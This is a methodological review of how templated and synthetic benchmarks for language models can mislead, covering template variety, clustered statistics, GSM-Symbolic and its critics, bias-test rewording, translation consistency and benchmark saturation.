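High scores on the generated tasks do not reliably indicate gains on other tests. *Reasoning Core* (2026) compares the effects of training a small model on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks separately. The tasks on which the model ended with middling scores helped most on other tests, and tasks it mastered helped no more than these. One suggested explanation is that the model can master some tasks by learning a narrow range of possible answers.

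Designers of these generators also try to remove surface cues. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a logic generator that uses new random strings as predicates in every problem and shuffles the order of the rules and answers. It creates each false answer by corrupting a randomly chosen rule from the proof, so that a model can't use the position of the change to identify false answers. These measures address cues that the designers anticipated.

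Translating templates into more languages doesn't make their wording more natural. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) translated the templates for 94 tasks to cover 14 languages. The paper acknowledges that templates do not fully represent how language varies in real life. For example, to avoid problems with plurals, it replaced ordinary phrases for a number of tigers with "tiger:" followed by the number.

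The clearest case of learning that did not transfer comes from theory of mind. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), reinforcement learning raised small models' scores by more than 40 points on datasets that included Hi-ToM, but the models did no better than before on OpenToM, a dataset kept out of training. The simple rule that Zhong and colleagues found for Hi-ToM would have let the models earn most of the rewards on that dataset without tracking what anyone believes.

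## Adding variety and measuring how much there is

Researchers can learn more about a model from a few new templates than from thousands of new items generated from the old ones. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' models learned more from many generators than from one.

### Fillers, structures and situations

The items in a suite can differ in their fillers, their sentence structures and the situations they describe. Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" in "The doctor was paid by the actor" changes only a filler. "It was the actor who paid the doctor" has a different structure but describes the same event. "The actor had forgotten the doctor's bill" describes a different situation, so the designer has to work out again what follows from it.

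Fillers are the easiest part to vary. Someone has to write each new structure by hand, and a new situation also takes some invention. Suites therefore often have many fillers but little other variety. KITMUS, for example, draws on 20,000 surnames, but every one of its texts describes some people meeting and then has a sentence about one person's work.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, describe an extreme case: an earlier team's test of gender stereotypes in natural language inference, which has about 2 million items, all from one template. The premise has the form "A [subject] [verb] a [object]", and the hypothesis replaces the subject with a gendered word, so "A doctor bought a coat" becomes "A woman bought a coat". The right answer is always "neutral".

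### What each addition costs

Designers have several ways to add variety, and each one weakens some of the control that templates provide.

| Addition | Variety it adds | Control it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Larger slot pools | Fillers | The label may be wrong for some words, and rare words or large numbers can make items harder |
| More templates | Structures, and situations if the new templates describe new events | Each template needs its own label and check, and some phrases may occur with only one label |
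| Distractor sentences | Length, distance between facts and, to a small extent, situations | A sentence may hint at the answer or change it |
| Words suggested by a language model | Fillers | The pool leans towards words that this model finds likely |
| Paraphrases by a language model | Structures and often situations | The designer no longer chooses the wording, so the meaning may change |

Distractors can also change what an item tests. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to templates based on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7% without the remarks and 77.4% with them, and the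 much smaller Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

Ignoring irrelevant information is useful, but it is a different ability from setting up a calculation. Some of the remarks are also less clearly irrelevant than the designers intended. The question in one item is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A model that leaves out the donated food gets the item wrong, but a person might do the same, because people usually mention a condition only if it matters. The noise sentences in KITMUS have nothing to do with the question, which avoids this problem but probably also makes them easier to ignore.

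Paraphrasing by a language model adds the most variety for the least work, but someone has to check that each paraphrase still has the same answer. Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026), in *CombEval*, found a way to automate this for counting problems. Their program writes each problem in a formal language, and a solver computes the exact answer. A template then turns the problem into stiff English, such as "From set_0, we select 7 elements without replacement to form choose_0." The check on a paraphrase has three steps:

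1. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the problem as a short story, for example about a coach who picks 7 of 10 students for a debating team.
2. The same model translates the story back into the formal language.
3. The solver computes the answer to the translation, and the program keeps the story only if this matches the original answer.

The check is good, but it can miss errors because different problems can have the same answer. There are 120 ways to choose 7 students from 10 and also 120 ways to choose 3, so a story with the wrong team size could pass. The check also removes stories that Gemini could not translate back correctly, so the remaining ones may be clearer than ordinary paraphrases. Most language tasks have no solver, and if people have to check every paraphrase instead, templates save much less labour.

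### Why the number of items misleads

Suppose a suite has 2,000 items, 80 from each of 25 templates. If a model misreads one template's sentence pattern, it will probably fail most of that template's 80 items, and the failures after the first few add little information.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per template and ρ (rho) is the similarity of outcomes within a template. ρ is 0 if, once a model's average score is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another from the same template, and 1 if all items from a template have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would measure the model's average equally well.

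If ρ = 0.1 for the suite above, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.1 = 8.9, so the 2,000 items carry as much information as about 225 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, treating the items as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points. Using 225 items instead gives 2.7 points, which raises the 95% margin of error from about 2 points to about 5.

Generating more items from the same templates hardly helps. Ten times as many items would be equivalent to 247 independent items instead of 225, and the limit is 25 / 0.1 = 250 however many are generated. Spreading the original 2,000 items over 250 templates would make them equivalent to almost 1,200 independent items.

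The formula assumes that all templates have the same number of items. When they don't, the total can be even more misleading. Seshadri and colleagues examined a toxicity detection test in which one of the five templates produced 72,000 of the about 75,700 items. The overall score is therefore almost the same as the score for that template.

The value of ρ also depends on the model. On HANS, BERT answered nearly all items correctly for some templates and none for others, which puts ρ close to 1. To estimate how BERT would do on other templates of this kind, the 30,000 items are therefore little more useful than 30 independent ones.

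### Templates as a sample of language

Correcting for the design effect makes sense only if the templates stand for a larger set of sentences that the designer could have written. In a debate among psychologists, Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that language researchers often treated their particular words and sentences as if there were no others, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, summarise the danger as making broad claims about language that hold only because of the material sampled.

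Suppose a psychologist finds that people read twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those forty words, but it doesn't show that people read nouns faster in general, because a few of the chosen nouns may be unusually easy. Similarly, adding more fillings to a templated suite makes the score for each template more precise but doesn't show how a model would score on other templates. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies this argument, made by Clark, to claims about GPT-4's abilities.

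A researcher who makes claims only about the 25 templates can treat them as fixed and doesn't need the correction. But papers usually draw conclusions about negation or reasoning in general, and those conclusions need the correction because the templates are only a sample of the possible ones.

A common correction is the clustered standard error, which is based on how much the templates' average scores differ. If all templates have the same number of items, it is the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of templates. In the example with 25 templates, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 13.3 points, and 13.3 / √25 is again 2.7 points. Miller recommends such methods for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, clustered standard errors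 can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

Another method is to resample whole templates. A program draws 25 templates at random, with replacement, from the 25 in the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score on all the items from the drawn templates, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Drawing single items instead would give too narrow a range. Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents in MemoReason for the same reason.

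Neither method can help a suite with one template. The 2 million inference items give a very precise result for one sentence pattern, but they don't show how much that result would change with another.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Seshadri and colleagues measured how much such results change when the templates are reworded. They took templates from four published tests of social bias and reworded them by hand, for example by switching between active and passive voice or replacing a word with a synonym. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions. They ran the tests on RoBERTa, with additional training for three of the four tasks.

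One test measures whether RoBERTa, when filling a gap in a sentence, associates a trait more with men or with women. The test's only template is "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]," and with it RoBERTa associated 21% of negative traits more with men. The figure was 71% with "was" instead of "is", and 3% with "can be described as". Averaged over four rewordings, it was 55%, 162% higher than the original figure. In the inference test that has one template, rewording made the average difference between male and female words 81% smaller.

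In the sentiment test, Seshadri and colleagues asked whether a model rates sentences about men as more positive than the same sentences about women. Of 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original template. Twelve of those only moved between a significant difference and no significant difference, which a small change can cause. The other one reversed the direction of the bias.

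Some of the rewordings also change the meaning a little. Unlike "She is honest", "She was honest" suggests that she may no longer be. But such a small change seems unlikely to explain why the share of negative traits that a model associates with men more than triples. The experiment is good evidence that a single template can't support a general claim about a model's bias. RoBERTa dates from 2019, though, so the experiment provides no evidence about current models.

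In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14. They used both as decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of possible answers instead of writing text. The models rated the intelligence of residents of 500 places from 0.0 to 9.9. Nothing about a place justifies such a rating, so a model is biased if its ratings are lower where infant mortality, a sign of poverty, is higher.

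GPT-6 Luna had seemed almost unbiased on one measure because it rated nearly every place at about 5. Wongso and colleagues wanted to know whether its developers had tuned it to the published wording, so they tried four other wordings. The table shows the correlation between the ratings and infant mortality when the models saw only a place's coordinates. A value of −1 would mean that the ratings fall steadily as infant mortality rises.

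| Version of the question | Jev-1.14 | GPT-6 Luna | Refusals by GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.75 | −0.48 | 10% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.75 | −0.41 | 4% |
| Paraphrased topic ("How smart the people who live here are") | −0.73 | −0.58 | 0% |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.72 | −0.21 | 17% |
| Reversed scale | −0.76 | −0.49 | 61% |

Jev's bias hardly changed. GPT-6 Luna's bias became weaker or stronger, but the model did not look less biased under the original wording than under the others. The clearest effect was on refusals, which rose to 61% when 0.0 stood for the highest intelligence. The correlation in that row comes from the 39% of places that the model agreed to rate, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. When the models saw place names instead of coordinates, GPT-6 Luna's correlation disappeared under the reversed scale (−0.01) but remained under the other versions.

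Reversing a scale also makes the question harder. Wongso and colleagues included questions with known answers to check that the models could still do the task. Jev failed this check for infant mortality under the reversed scale, where its ratings no longer matched the facts. Such control questions can show, with little extra work, whether a rewording has changed the task.

Zhou and colleagues tested accuracy instead of bias. They gave four models 300 counting problems in both the template version and the verified story version.

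| Model | Template correct | Story correct | Both correct | Only one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% |

The last column follows from the other three. Accuracy on the two versions never differed by more than about two points, so the stiff template language did not noticeably lower any model's accuracy. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each solved only one of the two versions for about one problem in seven, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5.5 was much more consistent. A suite with one wording per problem can therefore estimate a model's average accuracy well without reliably showing which problems the model can solve.

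The stories change both the sentence structures and the situations, so the comparison can't show which caused the inconsistency. The comparison also uses problems whose logic stays the same in any wording. The bias tests may be more sensitive to wording because they measure small differences in a model's preferences, which have no right answer to keep them stable.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

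Mirzadeh and colleagues studied the effect of changing only the fillers. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They divided these into 50 test sets, each with one version of every question, and tested 25 models.

The scores varied from set to set, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data. They hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from that data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

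Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, replied that the variation between sets is no larger than chance predicts. If a model has a probability p of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / 100).

For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.821, the standard deviation is 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 sets are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 17 points for Phi-3.5-mini and about 18 for Gemma 2 9B, and the observed gaps are smaller than that.

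They are smaller because the templates differ in difficulty. Every set contains the same mixture of easy and hard templates, which makes the sets more alike than random samples would be. This also allows a rough estimate of ρ:

ρ ≈ 1 − (observed standard deviation / standard deviation by chance)²

The observed standard deviations were 3.38 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 2.99 for Gemma 2 9B, which gives ρ of about 0.2 and 0.5, both higher than the 0.1 assumed in the earlier illustration. With 50 items per template, the 5,000 items are equivalent to only about 400 independent items for the first model and about 200 for the second.

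The variation still shows that these models solved some versions of a question and failed others. Ivanova and colleagues point out that arithmetic slips could cause this even if a model always chose the right steps. That explanation works less well for an experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues that changed only the names and left the arithmetic the same. Scores still varied, though less than when the numbers changed.

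Larger numbers in the new versions could explain part of the drop from the original questions. In one template, the original question has 14 bouncy balls, but the new versions have between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this template right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. But the estimate covers only one template, and for Llama 3 8B the difference was only 0.8 points.

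The critics also objected that the statistical test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive statistical testing would not add much to its main point. They accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions.

Długosz and colleagues then ran 20 of the models again and analysed every answer. They used a statistical model to test whether the new versions were harder than the originals after accounting for the difficulty of each template. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect for four of the eight. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared with each of four alternative prompts.

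A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, particularly with only 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on the average new set. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so the 21 results are far from independent. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, all the models would have benefited. The evidence supports a real drop for some small models from 2024, with several possible causes, but not a general conclusion that language models can't reason.

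### Searching for harder fillings

Mondorf and colleagues look for the hard fillings that random sampling misses. They record a model's internal activity when it answers fillings of a template correctly, then measure how far its activity on a new filling is from that recorded activity. Wrong answers tend to have larger distances. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a larger distance than a right one 80% of the time.

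The search changes one slot at a time, keeps the 16 fillings with the largest distances and repeats this for 15 rounds. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B failed all the remaining fillings for a typical template. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower than on the original questions across all the fillings the search tried, and 9.7% lower across the same number of random fillings. For the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by only 2.3% even with the search.

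Mondorf and colleagues argue that random sampling overstates how robust models are. This is true if robustness means solving every version of a problem, which a user of an autonomous system might want. A searched set can't replace a random one as a measure of average accuracy, since its items were chosen because the model finds them hard. The set also differs for each model, which makes comparisons between models less direct. Not all the hard fillings reveal failures of reasoning. At medium distances, the models' responses mostly contained small arithmetic errors, while those at large distances were often completely wrong.

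### What diversity indices miss

Researchers can also measure variety from the text, without running a model. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A low average similarity over many pairs of texts suggests a diverse collection.

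*Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2024) uses these and other indices to compare templated football reports with human-written passages about American football from an existing reading-comprehension dataset.

| Index | Templated | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard similarity of two passages | 0.22 | 0.16 |
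| Type-token ratio | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Shared verbs in neighbouring sentences | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of meaning between neighbouring sentences | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Ratio of pronouns to nouns | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The templated passages shared more words with one another than the human-written ones did, but they repeated words and verbs less within a passage. Schlegel and colleagues found the small differences surprising, since a few templates and a simple grammar had produced all the templated text.

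The indices overrate the diversity of templated text because most of them count words. "Servin is a judge" and "Kea is a baker" come from the same template, but they share only two of their six different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor was paid by the doctor" have different structures, but they share four of six words, so their similarity is 0.67. The pair from a single template therefore scores as more diverse. A designer can improve the score just by adding names to a slot pool. Another weakness is that the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" recur.

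Schlegel and colleagues also found a regularity in their templated text that none of these indices could reveal. The suite tests whether a model notices words that cancel an event, as in "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away." They trained RoBERTa on an ordinary reading-comprehension dataset and 1,000 templated examples, half of which contained such a word. Of the test items that the model solved without the word, it also solved 94% when the word was included.

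They then moved the word to a place where it doesn't affect the answer, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away." The model solved 0.03% of these items. It had learned to skip any sentence that contained "almost" or a similar word, which worked in training because every such word in the templated examples cancelled the event.

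## Whether results on templated items hold for natural text

In ordinary writing people also use "almost" for distances, ages and prices, so RoBERTa would make errors there by skipping every sentence with that word. When natural text replaces templated text, a score may rise or fall, two models may swap ranks, or a weakness may turn out to concern sentences that hardly anyone writes. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a model may lose twenty points on natural text and still be the best of those tested.

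### Where the mismatch comes from

Templated sentences can contain rare words as often as common ones, unlike natural text. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021, *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*) tested whether systems that translate English into Dutch give the same translation when an American word replaces its British synonym. They put each of 20 word pairs into the same number of templated sentences, although "football" occurs 33,125 times in the training corpus and "flautist" only 112 times. The two translations were identical in 68% of cases for "football" and "soccer", but in only 10% for "flautist" and "flutist". An average over the 20 pairs gives these two pairs the same weight, so it probably makes the systems look less consistent than they would be on ordinary text.

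Templated sentences also tend to be short. Those used by Dankers and colleagues, such as "The poet criticises the king", have about 9 tokens, compared with 16 for sentences in the corpus.

Designers usually test one phenomenon at a time, whereas real sentences mix several. In another of the translation tests, changing one clause should leave the translation of the next clause unchanged. This is reasonable for the sentences about the poet and the king, but not for "She hated bananas and she liked dates", where the first clause helps show that the dates are fruit. The templates avoid this problem because they contain no such ambiguous words, but a system that translates real text has to translate most clauses independently and still notice when one clause affects the meaning of another.

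Templated sentences can be implausible, which is also a common complaint about BLiMP. One of the translation templates produces "The mother thinks that the fathers scream carefully." If a system translates this oddly, the cause may be the adverb rather than the grammar under test.

Templates also leave out context that would help a reader. When Dankers and colleagues placed English idioms among ten random words, a translation system translated nearly all of them literally. For example, "out of the blue" became "uit het blauwe", which means nothing in Dutch. The same system rarely made this mistake when the idiom appeared in a sentence.

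Balanced labels change the score even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Half of the HANS items for the overlap shortcut are entailments. Among the MNLI training pairs that fit this shortcut, the share is 2,158 out of 2,419, or 89.2%. BERT got 95% of the entailed overlap items in HANS right and 16% of the others, an average of 55.5%. With the proportions of MNLI, the same two rates would give

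0.892 × 95% + 0.108 × 16% ≈ 86%.

The lower figure makes the shortcut visible, and the higher one is closer to what a user with MNLI-like text would experience.

Finally, a suite covers only what its designer thought to include. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds items for a given use in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When they changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of relevant items dropped sharply. A good score for "programming" may therefore mostly measure performance in Python. The same can happen with negation or pronouns if a designer writes templates for only the most familiar constructions.

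Having people write the text doesn't remove all of these problems. De Vries and colleagues describe a large collection of questions about images, made partly with blind users in mind. The people who wrote the questions could see the images and were told to stump "a smart robot". A blind user who wants to know what is in a tin would ask different questions.

These differences can raise or lower a score. Short sentences and unambiguous words make a task easier, while strange content and missing context make it harder.

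### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows "jump" and "walk twice", for example, can understand "jump twice" without having heard it before. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared tests of this ability to see whether they rank models in the same order.

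Sun and colleagues ranked six types of model on each of 18 ways of splitting four datasets into training and test items. One way to split a dataset is to keep the longest items for the test. Programs generated two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS. SCAN has commands such as "turn left after jump twice", which the model must turn into a sequence of actions, and COGS has English sentences that the model must turn into logical formulas. People wrote the questions in the other two, GeoQuery and Spider, and the model must turn these questions into database queries.

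They call the agreement between two splits concurrence and measure it with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ (tau). Six models form 15 pairs. For each pair, one checks whether both splits put the same model ahead. If C pairs come out in the same order and D in the opposite order, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / 15.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree, and −1 for reversed rankings. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

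| Splits compared | Number of comparisons | Average τ | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both human-written | 28 | 0.54 | 77% |
| Both synthetic | 45 | 0.22 | 61% |
| One of each | 80 | 0.19 | 60% |

Ordering each pair at random would give 50% agreement. Perfect agreement is unrealistic, because retraining the same models from different random starting points changes their ranking. The average τ between such repetitions on one split was 0.76. Even allowing for this variation, synthetic tests agreed poorly with human-written ones, and hardly better with each other. If being synthetic were a single property that favoured certain models, the synthetic tests should have agreed with each other.

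The contrast between 0.54 and 0.19 is weaker evidence about templates than it seems. SCAN supplies eight of the ten synthetic splits, so it is in 44 of the 45 comparisons between synthetic splits and 64 of the 80 mixed ones. It also has a tiny command language and a different task from the other three datasets. GeoQuery and Spider both ask for database queries, and the same earlier team defined their splits. Their results may agree because the tasks are similar, not because people wrote the questions.

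COGS allows a partial check, since it is synthetic but closer in task to GeoQuery and Spider, the two human-written datasets. Its average τ with all the other splits was 0.36, the highest of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues also compared splits of all four datasets that test only longer items. On these, COGS had a τ of 0.54 with GeoQuery and 0.26 with Spider, while GeoQuery and Spider had a τ of 0.23 with each other. Every comparison with SCAN was close to zero. These are single comparisons of six models, so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that SCAN accounts for much of the disagreement.

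The kind of generalisation tested mattered less than the dataset. The average τ was 0.38 between splits of the same dataset that tested different kinds of generalisation, and 0.32 between different datasets that tested the same kind.

Sun and colleagues found that changing only the vocabulary could change how models ranked. When they replaced some words in three of the datasets with invented strings, the pretrained models, BART and T5, lost much of their accuracy, while the models without pretraining did not. τ between the original and changed versions of a split ranged from 0.23 to 0.69, always below the agreement that repeated training would produce. A suite with invented words may therefore rank models differently from one with ordinary words, even if the sentence patterns are identical. All six types of model are much older than current ones, and most of them had to learn each task from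 its training set, so these figures don't apply to models that answer without further training.

### The same translation tests on three kinds of sentence

Comparing whole datasets changes the task, the vocabulary and the style all at once. Dankers and colleagues kept the task and the systems constant and varied the sentences. They trained translation systems on up to 69 million pairs of English and Dutch sentences and tested them on three kinds of material:

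- Synthetic sentences come from ten templates with single-word slots, such as "The poet criticises the king."
- Semi-natural sentences put long phrases from real text into simple templates. In one, a man reads an article about "the development of ascites in rats with liver cirrhosis".
- Natural sentences come directly from the corpus.

A sentence can have several good translations, so the researchers measured consistency instead of correctness. In one test, they joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed exactly the same. In another, they replaced a word with a synonym and compared the whole translations. The table shows the percentage of unchanged translations for the systems with the least and the most training data.

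| Change in the input | Training pairs | Synthetic | Semi-natural | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noun in the first sentence | 1 million | 81 | 65 | 58 |
| One noun in the first sentence | 69 million | 92 | 76 | 72 |
| The whole first sentence | 1 million | 53 | 29 | 25 |
| The whole first sentence | 69 million | 82 | 49 | 47 |
| A synonym | 1 million | 49 | 34 | 37 |
| A synonym | 69 million | 76 | 62 | 63 |

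The translation systems were far more consistent on synthetic sentences than on natural ones, but systems trained on more data were more consistent on all three kinds of sentence. A researcher who tested only synthetic sentences would therefore have correctly concluded that more training data improves consistency, but would have overestimated how consistent the translations are on natural text.

Most of the drop occurs between the synthetic and the semi-natural sentences, and the difference between semi-natural and natural text is small. Semi-natural sentences are still templated, but they contain real phrases. For the tests with two sentences, Dankers and colleagues chose natural sentences of similar length and word frequency. The results seem to differ because the material put into the templates is simple, rather than because templates are used.

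Length explains part of this, because a longer translation has more places where something can change. If each word had the same independent chance of staying the same, a consistency of 82% over 9 words would fall to 0.82^(16/9), or about 70%, over 16 words. The measured values were 49% and 47%, so more complicated structure or rarer vocabulary probably contributed too.

Two inconsistent translations can both be acceptable. Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the tests that changed a noun or a neighbouring sentence, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were harmless rephrasings, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English, and 6% concerned formatting. The errors included "donut" translated as the word for donkey.

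The templates made the systems look better at keeping a translation stable, but generally made them look worse at idioms. Idioms should not be translated word by word, and the systems made this mistake more often in synthetic and semi-natural sentences than in natural ones. For "look the other way", literal translations by the system with the most training data peaked during training at 91% in synthetic sentences, 90% in semi-natural ones and 55% in natural ones. The pattern did not hold for every idiom. For "from scratch", the peaks were 50%, 40% and 90%, respectively.

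### Short tests of bias and realistic tasks

Tests of social bias differ more from actual use, because a short templated question may have little in common with what people ask a model to do. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three short tests of gender bias with three writing tasks, using the same 40 occupations throughout.

In one short test, the model decides whom the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", first with "he" and then with "she". The other two use the template "{occupation} is" and compare how likely the model is to continue with a male or a female word. In the writing tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a description of an imaginary software user, or a short text for people learning English. The Llama 2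 models wrote 30 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers counted the pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

They calculated three measures of bias:

- Neutrality is the average distance between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average male share minus the average female share.
- Stereotype is the average advantage of the gender that is more common in the occupation.

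If 90% of the stories about physicians and 10% of those about secretaries have a male hero, the distance is 0.8 for each occupation. The neutrality score is then 0.8, a strong bias, but the skew is 0 because the two differences cancel out. The measures can give different results for the same texts, so Lum and colleagues compared each short test only with the same measure on the writing tasks.

Among the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters had the least bias on all three short tests. Applying three measures to each of the three writing tasks gives nine comparisons, and the same model had the least bias in two of them, one for the language exercises and one for the bedtime stories. A model picked at random would have the least bias in three of the nine on average. Results for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar.

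This is good evidence against choosing a model by its score on a short bias test, but it doesn't show that the templates were at fault. There are only nine comparisons among three models, and they are not independent. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results, so no short test could have matched them all. Each task was itself a templated test, with a single prompt and a slot for the occupation, and other wordings might have changed the results. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base their prompts on a systematic review of what people type.

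The tasks may also measure different things under the same name. A pronoun question has a right answer, which a model can find by working out who was overwhelmed with clients. A request for a story about a physician doesn't determine the character's gender, so the model's choice depends on its own tendencies. A model could pass the pronoun test because it understands text well and still write nearly all its physicians as men.

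### Commonsense benchmarks as predictors

Benchmarks that aren't built from templates can also be poor predictors of performance on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on four commonsense benchmarks, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They checked whether scores on these benchmarks predicted scores on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge. These tasks cover areas such as sarcasm, indirect requests, false beliefs and the order of events in a dialogue. Because a better model may simply do better on everything, they used parts of BLiMP and two sets of factual and mathematical questions as controls.

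The benchmarks clearly predicted results on two of the eight tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP, which concerns the physical consequences of actions. For some tasks, such as recognising what a speaker implies, several correlations were negative. On average, a model's rank changed by six places between a benchmark and a task. Even in the best case, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had only about one model in common.

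The controls show how hard such correlations are to interpret. BLiMP scores predicted accuracy on the dialogue task, although the grammar BLiMP tests, such as where "himself" may appear, doesn't help in judging how long a meeting lasts. A more likely explanation is that both scores reflect a model's general quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that statistical methods for extracting abilities from many benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. When Gevers and Daelemans took size, model family and the control scores into account, none of the correlations between commonsense benchmarks and other tasks remained significant. However, with 23 models and so many adjustments, the analysis could easily have missed a real connection.

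A second analysis was more favourable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a prediction formula to five families of models and tested it on the sixth. They measured its success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones. For accuracy on False Beliefs, model size and control scores alone gave an R² of −0.28, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, adding them raised it from 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense scores helped much less, or not at all, with most of the other tasks.

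None of the repaired benchmarks was a systematically better predictor of behaviour elsewhere than the original. Earlier projects, including one by Gevers, Daelemans and others, had removed faulty items from two of the benchmarks and paraphrased the other two. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, but its paraphrased version's was only 0.35. Cleaner items are still worth having for other reasons.

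The study's outcome tasks are tests, not samples of real use, and some have as few as 31 or 60 items. The study also scored every model by the probability of fixed answer options, which is not how people use models. If benchmarks predict other tests this unevenly, we can't assume that they predict performance in everyday use.

### Whether templated benchmarks wear out sooner

Templated tests might also lose their value sooner, because models can learn their regularities. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this loss, which they call saturation, in 60 benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its apparent ceiling that the scores no longer show which is better.

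Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the uncertainty of that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, SE is the standard error of their difference, and R is unrelated to the R² of the prediction formula. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. To keep huge test sets from dominating, the researchers calculate SE as if a set of n items had only √n items. On the mathematics benchmark Math-500, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The 500 items count as about 22, which gives an SE of 3.4 points, an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.92. This S falls in the highest of five categories.

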